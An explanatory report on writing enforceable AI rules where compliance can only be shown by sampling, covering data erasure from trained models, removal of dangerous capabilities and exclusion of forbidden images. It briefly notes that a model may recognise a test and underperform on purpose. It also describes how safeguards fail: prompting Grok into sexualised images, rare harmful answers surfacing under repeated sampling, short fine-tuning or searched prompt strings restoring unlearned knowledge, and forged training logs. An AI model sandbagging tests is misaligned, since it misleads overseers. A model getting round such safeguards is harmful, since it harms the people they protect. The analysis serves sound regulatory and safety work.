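# Writing enforceable AI rules when compliance can only be shown statistically

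## Why some AI duties can only be tested by sampling

A statistical compliance rule is a legal duty that a regulator checks by testing a sample and accepting a stated margin of error, because nobody can observe compliance directly. Regulators of medicines, vehicle exhaust and health records have used such rules for decades. Several duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to be checked this way, such as removing a person's data from a trained model, making a model unable to help with a dangerous task, and keeping a forbidden kind of material out of its output. Each duty requires that something be absent from the model or its output, and the evidence for that absence is a count of failures over a finite number of trials.

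### Deleting a record and changing a model

A shop can delete the row containing a customer's address from its database and then search for it. If the search finds nothing, the row is gone from that database, and an inspector who repeats the search will get the same result. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this conclusive check with the checks available for trained models, which give only probabilities.

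The difference comes from how a model stores information. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the model predicts text well. No single parameter holds the customer's address. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever the model retains of its training data is implicit in the parameters, and that measuring the influence of one training record on the result remains an open problem. The paper concludes that the usual legal assumption, that data are either deleted or not, no longer fits.

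A model's answers cannot prove whether it retained a person's record either. The model can mention the person by inferring a true fact from other material or inventing a false one. If an answer leaves the person out, a differently worded question may still reveal the fact. Most chatbots also draw each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

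Access to a model's parameters helps an inspector, but less than one might hope. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sorts methods of verifying removal into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internals. Examining the internals often requires the developer's cooperation and more computing. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard mechanism of either kind.

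### Three duties and a case of each

Erasure is the duty to remove a person's data, including the data's influence on any model already trained on it. In the European Union, this duty rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lin and colleagues report that the photo-storage company Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI kept personal data after people had explicitly asked for deletion. Even if such a firm later deletes the photographs from its database, a model trained on them may still carry their influence. The firm can retrain the model without the photographs, at great expense, or try machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if they had never been used.

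Capability removal is the duty to make a model unable, not merely unwilling, to help with a specified dangerous task. An inspector would have to run something like the tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether versions of the company's Claude models would give instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals, including chlorine gas, and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had another model write 100,000 queries. The tested models still had the knowledge, and the team found that a query that nearly always produces a refusal can occasionally produce useful instructions. A run of refusals therefore doesn't show that the capability is gone.

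Content exclusion is the duty to keep a specified kind of material out of a model's output. An EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Earlier that year, the chatbot Grok had shown how hard such a duty is to verify. In January its developer, xAI, announced "technological measures" to prevent users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters then gave Grok a series of prompts and still obtained sexualised images, even after warning it that the subjects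 did not consent. Grok's behaviour also depended on where it was used. Its public account on X had stopped producing the same flood of images, but the chatbot still produced them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Nine reporters were enough to show that the system could still produce the material, but no number of reporters could have shown that it couldn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that a model has the capability, while a test that finds no such output is weak evidence that the model lacks it. When the output is rare, even a capable model will usually pass the test. Kaur works in the research lab of a security vendor, which has an interest in the subject, but the argument is elementary probability and anyone can check it.

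### What 300 clean prompts show

Suppose an inspector draws 300 prompts at random from a large, specified collection, gives each to the model once and sees no failures. The whole collection is the test population, and the 300 prompts are the sample. The inspector wants to know the failure rate, which is the share of cases in the test population in which the model breaks the rule, but has seen only the sample.

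Suppose for a moment that the true failure rate were 1%. Each prompt would then pass with probability 0.99, and all 300 would pass with probability $0.99^{300}$, which is about 4.9%. A clean run would be a rare piece of luck. At any higher failure rate it would be rarer still, so the inspector can rule out rates of 1% and above with 95% confidence. Rates below 1% remain open: 0.5%, 0.1% and zero are all compatible with what the inspector saw. For a sample of $n$ independent prompts the highest rate still open is the $p$ that solves

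$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that no trial participant suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes, and the accompanying warning, that seeing no events does not make the risk zero, has a classic statement in a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

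The range from zero to 1% is a 95% confidence interval, which means that the method used to compute it would produce a range containing the true failure rate in 95% of repeated inspections. It does not mean that this model's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the inspector had reason to believe before the inspection.

When failures do occur, the interval also has a lower end. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61% with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. If a rule's limit (the highest failure rate it allows) were 5%, the observed rate would be under the limit, but the true rate could easily be over it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, uses three verdicts for such cases: kept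 if the whole interval lies at or below the limit, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. The 13 failures would therefore satisfy a limit of 7%, break a limit of 1%, and leave a limit of 5% undetermined. A statute that provides only for "compliant" and "non-compliant" has to specify which one applies when the result is undetermined.

Two kinds of wrong verdict are possible. A false pass clears a system that in truth breaks the limit, and the public bears the harm. A false fail rejects a system that in truth meets the limit, and the developer bears the cost. Kaur calculated how often a system would get through a test with no failures at all:

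| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Each entry is the probability of a false pass if the limit is below the rate in that row. The two middle columns match the sizes of published safety test sets, which detect common failures well but rare ones poorly.

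Tests can just as easily produce false fails. If a rule sets the limit at 1% but rejects any system that fails even once in 300 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the rule allows, will fail the test 78% of the time. Even a model at 0.1% will fail it about one time in four. For a given number of prompts, a rule-writer can reduce false fails only by accepting more false passes, and vice versa.

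This arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent and drawn from the population the rule covers. Both assumptions often fail. Test-writers tend to produce variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well. By the standard correction that Kaur applies, 300 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. That raises the bound from 1% to nearly 2%. As for the population, Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts might closely resemble those of real attackers, but there seems to be no public collection of attackers' prompts large enough to check.

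The unit of counting can also differ. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared selected safety results from several developers. OpenAI's figure was for repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and Google's report on its Gemini model allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. None of these counts can go directly into the formula above, and a "0%" with no denominator gives no bound.

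### Small rates and large volumes

At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures a day, even though that rate sounds like compliance by any ordinary standard. The volume is realistic, since OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The 300 clean prompts don't rule out a failure rate of up to 1%, which would mean ten million failures per billion requests.

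An inspector who measures the failure rate on requests for forbidden images should multiply it by the number of those requests, not by all traffic. If a system receives a billion requests a day and one in a thousand is for a forbidden image, a 1% failure rate gives 10,000 failures a day.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent prompts without a failure, by the rule of three. Jones and colleagues point out that typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands. They instead estimate the probability that each test query draws out the forbidden behaviour, then extrapolate from the few highest probabilities. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts could help a developer decide what to fix first, but a possible tenfold error is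 large when the aim is to prove that a system meets a legal limit.

### Method, measurement and randomness

The claim that compliance with an AI duty is "only probabilistic" can mean any of three things, and a rule has to treat each one differently.

The claim that compliance can only be shown statistically may mean that the method of compliance carries a limited guarantee. Certified unlearning, for example, comes with a mathematical bound on how well anyone could tell the altered model apart from one retrained without the data. The bound allows some difference, and usually a small probability of a larger one. Even perfect measurement would not remove that allowance. Most unlearning methods may lack even this guarantee. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that theory has dealt mainly with much simpler models and that it remains poorly understood whether most methods can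 be certified.

They may mean that the measurement is noisy, because another 300 prompts would have given a somewhat different count. This uncertainty comes from the inspector's limited knowledge and shrinks as the sample grows.

The system itself may also behave randomly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer per request with randomness switched off, so that the model always chose the most likely next piece of text. Then they switched randomness on and made each request 10,000 times. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five. An inspector who tests with randomness switched off is not testing the system as users get it.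 These are small models, though, and the numbers may not carry over to the leading commercial ones.

More testing measures the randomness in a model's outputs more precisely but doesn't reduce it. A developer can't defend a failed test by saying the model is random, because the failure rate already includes the randomness that reaches users. Saying the sample was too small may be a good defence, and testing more prompts will resolve that problem. A developer who argues that no available method guarantees better results is disputing what the duty should have required.

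### The drafting problem

The EU's ban on nudification, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers any AI system that "generates or manipulates" the forbidden images and sets no permitted failure rate. Taken literally, one image is a breach, and any general image generator with enough users and a failure rate above zero will eventually produce one. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court may well read the words less strictly. If it does not, nearly every provider is in breach, and who is penalized depends on whom the authorities decide to pursue.

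Erasure shows how people come to quietly ignore a duty that is absolute on paper, so that a person who invokes the right may get nothing. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that only full retraining is proven to guarantee erasure, and that a person can therefore demand it under Article 17. They also cite the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, which says a company may in principle reject that request because retraining costs so much. The CNIL would also let a company show that it cannot identify the person in its model, which Grasshoff and colleagues fear could become a loophole.

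The other way is to write vaguely. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes the same ban as barring systems that lack "adequate technical safeguards". A provider whose safeguards stop 99% of attempts can call them adequate, and so can one whose safeguards stop 99.999%, though the first lets through a thousand times as many images. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) finds similar wording elsewhere in the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". Because the Act ties the appropriate level to a system's purpose and to the state of the art, the standard can rise with the technology, whereas a number in a statute goes out of date. But until someone supplies a number, an inspector who finds 13 failures out of 360 cannot say whether the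 provider has broken the law.

Setting a maximum failure rate is politically awkward. If a legislature sets it at one in a million for a service that handles a billion relevant requests a day, it has publicly accepted up to 1,000 failures a day.

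## Defining erasure of a person's data from a trained model

A rule must define what counts as a failed erasure before it can set a maximum failure rate, and existing statutes don't define it.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person demand erasure on any of six grounds, for instance that the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The company can refuse on any of five grounds, including freedom of expression and a legal duty to keep the data. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EDPB, the board of Europe's privacy regulators, lists both sets of grounds.

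California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to have a business delete personal information that it collected from them, which arguably excludes much of what a developer scrapes from other people's websites. A 2024 amendment provides that an AI system capable of outputting personal information can contain it. Neither the Act nor the amendment defines what counts as deleting that information from a model.

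*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, applies the right to erasure to both the training data and the model, unless the model is anonymous. Large language models that can provide information about real people are generally not anonymous. Whether the company must act on a request depends on how much harm disclosure would do and how much the remedy would cost. The developer of a large language model may therefore be able to refuse a public figure's request, but an insurer whose model reveals how it settled one customer's claim must in principle offer that customer a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant some requests that they can now refuse.

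A developer that receives a valid request can delete the source record, leave it out of future training, filter the person's details out of the system's answers, or leave the existing model alone. The CNIL accepts combinations of these, such as retraining periodically to deal with many requests at once and using filters in the meantime. It prefers a general filter that detects and masks personal data to a blacklist of people who objected, partly because a blacklist can change the system's answers in ways that reveal who is on it. Filtering can also block more than the person asked. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb, the company said it could block the date only by blocking everything ChatGPT said about that person.

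The European Commission has proposed making suppression a legal fallback for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the wording reproduced in CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, a developer that finds such data in a model would have to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation, which lists having to re-engineer the model as an example of disproportionate effort, so almost any removal from a large language model might qualify. The proposal is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament will probably agree its position in February 2027 and that any part of the text could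 still change.

### The 2025 joint action

European regulators have checked how organisations handle erasure in practice, but apparently not erasure from trained models. Thirty-two authorities questioned organisations about erasure during 2025, and 764 organisations replied. Nine of the authorities ran formal investigations and the other 23 gathered facts, according to the EDPB's February 2026 announcement of the results. The main report describes seven recurring problems, none of which concerns trained models.

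The authorities found problems with erasure even in ordinary databases. Half of them had concerns about backups, and some organisations that claimed to anonymise data instead of deleting them had only masked part of each record. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average". That rating rests largely on organisations' own reports, and many of their answers must describe plans rather than experience, because most of the organisations had received no erasure request in the previous two years. In Bulgaria, 14 of 23 respondents had received none in three years, according to the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026).

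The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. For a trained model, the definition of erasure determines what a developer would have to demonstrate.

### Four possible definitions

| Definition of erasure | What the developer must prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The model came from a training run without the person's data | Facts the model can still infer or invent |
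| Certified unlearning | No test can tell the altered model from a retrained one, beyond a stated bound | Whatever the bound allows |
| No detectable trace | A named test does not find the data | Traces that a better test would find |
| Output suppression | The system does not reveal the data to users | The data's influence on the parameters |

Even full retraining, which sounds the most definite, depends on the developer finding all of the person's data, including copies and quotations in other documents. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same remaining data produce different models. The retrained reference, meaning the model that would have resulted from training without the erased data, is therefore a range of possible models, and a rule should accept any model in that range.

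*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. A deletion then requires retraining only the model that used the deleted record. Developers of large language models don't generally build them this way.

Retraining doesn't help everyone with a legitimate complaint. The CNIL mentions people whom a chatbot wrongly describes as criminals or as dead. If the model made the claim up, there may be no record to remove, so a filter is the practical remedy. But a filter isn't enough for a patient who objects to a company exploiting their medical history, because it hides the history while the company goes on using what the model learned from it.

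Marino and colleagues distinguish output suppression from unlearning because suppression doesn't change the model's parameters. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that suppression can be more than an emergency measure, because people have so often bypassed output filters. A filter is usually part of the system around the model, so anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without it.

### How to read a certificate

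The bound in certified unlearning has a precise form. Call the original model $M$, the unlearning procedure $U$, the training procedure $A$ and the remaining data $D_r$. In the definition that Marino and colleagues use, $U$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearner if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

$$P[U(M) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D_r) \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning gives exactly the same range of models as retraining, with the same probabilities.

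Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain such bounds as limits on a test. Imagine an examiner who receives a model and must decide whether the developer retrained it without the person's data or only unlearned them. The examiner may use any method at all. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, which is the share of properly retrained models that the examiner wrongly reports as carrying the data. If $B$ is the set of models that would set off the alarm, the definition gives

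$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} a + \delta.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the examiner catches at most 2.7% of unlearned models, little more than the 1% expected by chance. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%. The swapped inequality gives a slightly tighter limit of 99.97%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest confidence after an alarm, starting from even odds |
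|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A developer can truthfully call its unlearning certified even when $\varepsilon = 8$, so a statute that requires certified unlearning without setting a maximum $\varepsilon$ requires very little.

The other number, $\delta$, needs a limit too. Suppose a developer properly retrains for 99 requests in 100, chosen at random, and ignores the other one. That procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1\%$. If 100,000 people asked for erasure, about 1,000 of them would not get it. A rule-writer should therefore set $\delta$ far below one divided by the expected number of requests.

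The rule also has to specify which model the unlearned model is compared with. Pandey and colleagues compare it with a retrained model that has also been run through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to remove, so that both carry the same kind of random noise. A certificate based on that comparison doesn't automatically hold for a comparison with a plain retrained model.

### Which models can have one

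Pandey and colleagues prove their bound for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Their procedure uses the slope and curvature of the training error to move the old parameters towards those that retraining would produce, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining gap. The proof depends on calculating how large that gap can be.

Certifying erasure is difficult even for simple models. Earlier certificates relied on two assumptions about the shape of the error. Pandey and colleagues show that these can't both hold when a model has about as many parameters as training records. Their own result avoids this problem, but the number of people it can remove at once must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records. With ten thousand times as many records, it can remove less than ten times as many people.

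A large language model has no single best set of parameters, and the parameters that training reaches depend on the order of the data. Adding noise can hide the difference between a model edited to remove a person's data and one retrained without it, but nobody seems to have found a bound on that difference tight enough for a large language model to remain useful after the required noise is added.

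Developers can also get a certificate by training with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record changes the result much. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the guarantee is strong enough, the original model is already within the permitted distance of a retrained one, so the developer can meet the definition while ignoring deletion requests. That may be reasonable, but it might surprise a legislature that adopted the definition.

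Google trained a small language model, VaultGemma, this way in 2025, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. The guarantee covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not each person. If someone's data appear in four stretches, the standard calculation gives that person a weaker guarantee, $\varepsilon = 8$.

### Testing for traces

Without a certificate, a developer can try to show that a test finds no trace of the data. The usual test is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than new text, so an examiner compares how well the model predicts the person's record with how well it predicts similar text it never saw. The comparison text also lets the examiner set the test's false-alarm rate.

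Such a test can disprove a certificate. If it flags 1% of retrained models and 10% of unlearned ones, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. It can't establish a certificate, because a better test might show that $\varepsilon$ is larger.

Membership inference also works poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. They attribute this partly to training sets so large that each text is used only about once, and partly to the overlap between texts inside and outside the set. Stronger tests that train many comparison models have since done better, but they require much more computation and their accuracy is still limited.

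If a weak test can't detect the person's data in the original model, the developer can pass an erasure rule without doing anything. A rule based on this definition should require the developer to show that the test detects the data before unlearning, because otherwise the result afterward isn't evidence that the data was erased.

An examiner can check a test by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data and seeing whether the test finds them later. Grasshoff and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on how the examiner designs the canaries and the prompts. The method requires control over training, so it doesn't help a company that bought its model. It also measures how much a model leaks in general, which may not settle one person's case.

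Even a good test gives only one result per person, either an alarm or no alarm. Suppose a regulator tests a model for traces of 1,000 people's data after erasure, using a test with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Perfect erasure would still produce about ten alarms, and unlearning with $\varepsilon = 1$ could produce about 27. The total is evidence about the developer's procedure, but an alarm for one person doesn't prove that the developer failed to erase that person's data.

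Developers can also take unlearning too far. If it makes a model unusually bad at predicting someone's record, an examiner can infer that the record was once in the training data. Marino and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect". An examiner who looks only for unusually good predictions would miss it.

### Why the final model cannot prove erasure

A more basic objection to testing the finished model is that the same parameters can arise with or without a person's data (Thudi et al., *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, 2022).

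Suppose a model is a single number, the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4 and 6, the model is 4. The person who supplied the 4 asks for erasure, and the developer retrains on 2 and 6. The model is still 4, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether the developer retrained or ignored the request.

Real models are more complex, but their training also uses averages. A neural network processes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change its parameters, applies the average change and moves on to the next batch. Thudi and colleagues took records of real training runs and replaced batches containing a chosen example with batches that lacked it but produced almost the same change. This gave them a plausible training history that never used the example but ended in nearly the same parameters. They conclude that erasure is a property of the process that produces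 the model, and that an auditor needs evidence about that process.

The argument doesn't show that the person in the toy case was harmed. Retraining would have given the same model, so the developer who ignored the request left that person no worse off, but lacks proof. The certified definition already reflects this, since its probabilities describe what a procedure would produce over many runs, and a finished model comes from only one.

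The argument also weakens the remedy it recommends, because a developer who can find substitute batches can use them to write a false training log. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) found that whether substitutes exist depends on how closely the resulting parameters must match the originals. When the match had to be exact, the paper proved that no substitute batch existed at training steps that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. It also found that small mismatches grow as training continues. An inspector who reruns steps from the log and demands an exact match would therefore be hard to fool. But large training runs spread over many chips often don't reproduce exactly, so the inspector would have to tolerate some mismatch, which a forger could exploit.

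If developers had to deposit a fingerprint of each training stage with a third party before any erasure request arrived, an inspector could compare a supposed retraining run with the original. A run that passed through nearly the same stages would be suspicious.

If a model recites a long passage that appeared only in the erased record, the erasure failed, regardless of what the developer's logs show. Proof that erasure succeeded has to come from records of the process, because tests of the finished model can only reveal failure.

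### When deletion exposes other people

Even perfect retraining can harm people who didn't request a deletion. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a median. Suppose five employees earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and their company publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, has her record deleted, and the company recalculates. If it takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30. Alice has learned another person's salary, which she couldn't have learned without the deletion.

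Publishing an exact median was arguably careless from the start, since the first figure was also somebody's salary. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task for which a company can safely publish a single noisy answer. But if the company recalculates the answer after every deletion, an attacker can delete a few records one at a time and reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the size of the dataset, though it can grow as slowly as one likes.

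A simpler version of the attack shows how it works. The company publishes a count of the values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. Each value occurs at most once in other people's data, and the attacker has planted a multiple of three copies of every value. The attacker picks a group of values and deletes two copies of each. The remainder for each value in the group is now two if somebody else holds it and one if nobody does, so the published count shows how many of the group's values other people hold. Deleting one more copy of each restores the original remainders, and the attacker moves on to another group. With enough overlapping groups, the attacker can work out nearly all the data, provided the noise in each published count isn't too large. This version requires the attacker to plant far more records than it exposes, but the full result removes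 that requirement.

These are constructed tasks, and the result doesn't demonstrate an attack on a language model. Cohen and colleagues say existing unlearning algorithms may be perfectly safe. But related attacks have worked on trained models. Grasshoff and colleagues cite work in which researchers compared a model before and after unlearning and recovered the data the developer had removed.

Both kinds of attack depend on seeing the model before and after a deletion. Retraining periodically to handle many requests at once, as the CNIL allows, would give an attacker fewer comparisons and mix different people's deletions, but each person would wait longer for erasure.

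Cohen and colleagues propose a further condition that someone who sees the original model and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about the remaining people than the original model and the deleted records already reveal. A rule could add this condition to an erasure duty but couldn't replace the duty with it, because a developer who ignored every deletion request would still satisfy the condition.

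## Defining the removal of a dangerous capability

Removing a capability should change a model far more than erasing one person's data, so the effect ought to be easier to measure. But the change may not last. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge can score well after someone trains it a little more.

### Refusal and inability

A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, as the Claude models tested by Jones and colleagues did. Developers usually teach refusal through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training after the main one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes an argument that fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities but leaves them in place. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

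A model that lacks a dangerous capability cannot help even when it does not refuse. To distinguish it from a model that merely refuses, an inspector has to eliminate the refusals, for instance by testing a version that the developer never trained to refuse. Even then, a low score can mislead, because the model may have recognised the test and underperformed, or the developer's attempt at removal may have damaged it so badly that it fails at everything.

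### Leaving the material out

The most direct way to make a model incapable of a dangerous task is to keep the relevant material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, and in some cases had a second program check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents.

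The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder version, where a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best protections added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and answered well when each question was preceded by the abstract of a relevant paper. The researchers point out that a person who can find such documents may gain little from a model that reads them. That seems right for single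 facts, but less so for a model that can find documents itself and use them to carry out a long task.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Filtering worked better as the models grew, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, and today's biggest open models have more than a thousand times as many.

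Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Loosening the filter to keep more harmless data also lets more hazardous data through, and larger models may need only a few examples to learn from. Shilov and colleagues therefore train the model to store what it learns from dangerous material in a reserved portion of its parameters, which they set to zero after training. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous documents tends to end up there too. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, where the aim was to remove knowledge of biology, this method gave a better trade-off than filtering and slowed training by 6%.

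### Unlearning and recovery

A developer whose model already has the capability can retrain it on filtered data or try unlearning. A widely used unlearning method, RMU, adjusts the parameters so that dangerous material produces scrambled signals inside the model while ordinary material produces much the same signals as before. No certificate like those described for erasure covers this kind of unlearning, and one would be hard to define because a capability doesn't come from a fixed list of records.

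Unlearned capabilities can return after very little fine-tuning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an earlier experiment in which the unlearning method RMU cut a model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning on five examples, none of them from the material to be forgotten, brought the score back to 62.4%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result with ten unrelated examples, from which the researchers who ran the experiment concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, as refusal training does.

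| Experiment | Method of removal | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, described by Feng and colleagues | Unlearning | 5 examples restored nearly the full score |
| 254-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues | Unlearning | 13 million tokens restored biology |
| The same | Filtering | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| The same | Reserved parameters | 92 million tokens |
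| 6.9-billion-parameter models, O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens |

The rows use different models and different standards of recovery, so they can be reliably compared only within one experiment. Thirteen million tokens is roughly a hundred long books. Rathi and Radford found a similar ordering. Their largest unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than a model trained with words and phrases removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than a model trained with documents removed.

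A dangerous capability can return without an attacker trying to restore it. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, and O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a protection that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material. The same training had no effect on the models trained on filtered data.

Unlearning may be improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for earlier methods and reports much better resistance for its own. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning in a model with about 3 billion parameters. Each method's developers chose the attacks, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat the tests.

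### Tests that teach

If a model's score rises after further training, the model may have had the knowledge all along or may have learned it during the test. Feng and colleagues argue that many evaluations can't distinguish between these two cases.

Researchers took a model released before anyone had written a particular quiz about invented authors, so it could not have known anything about them. After the researchers trained it on some of the questions, it did significantly better on the rest, which concerned different authors. The quiz evidently contained patterns that help a model guess. If a developer had removed knowledge of the authors from a model and an inspector had then tested it this way, the inspector would have reported recovering knowledge that wasn't there.

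Prompts can teach too. In an earlier attack, researchers had a computer search for a string of 100 tokens which, placed before each exam question, raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55%. Choosing among four answers takes two bits of information, so the correct answers amounted to about

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string could hold $100 \times \log_2 32000$, or about 1,500 bits, which is enough for all the answers. It probably held far less, since the search had used fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues also showed that such a string can carry real information. They trained a copy of a small model on the exam itself, used the copy to find a string, and gave the string to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

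The score also depends on the form of the answer. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers checked which letter it favoured, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The attack may therefore have recovered an ability to choose the right letter but little knowledge of biology.

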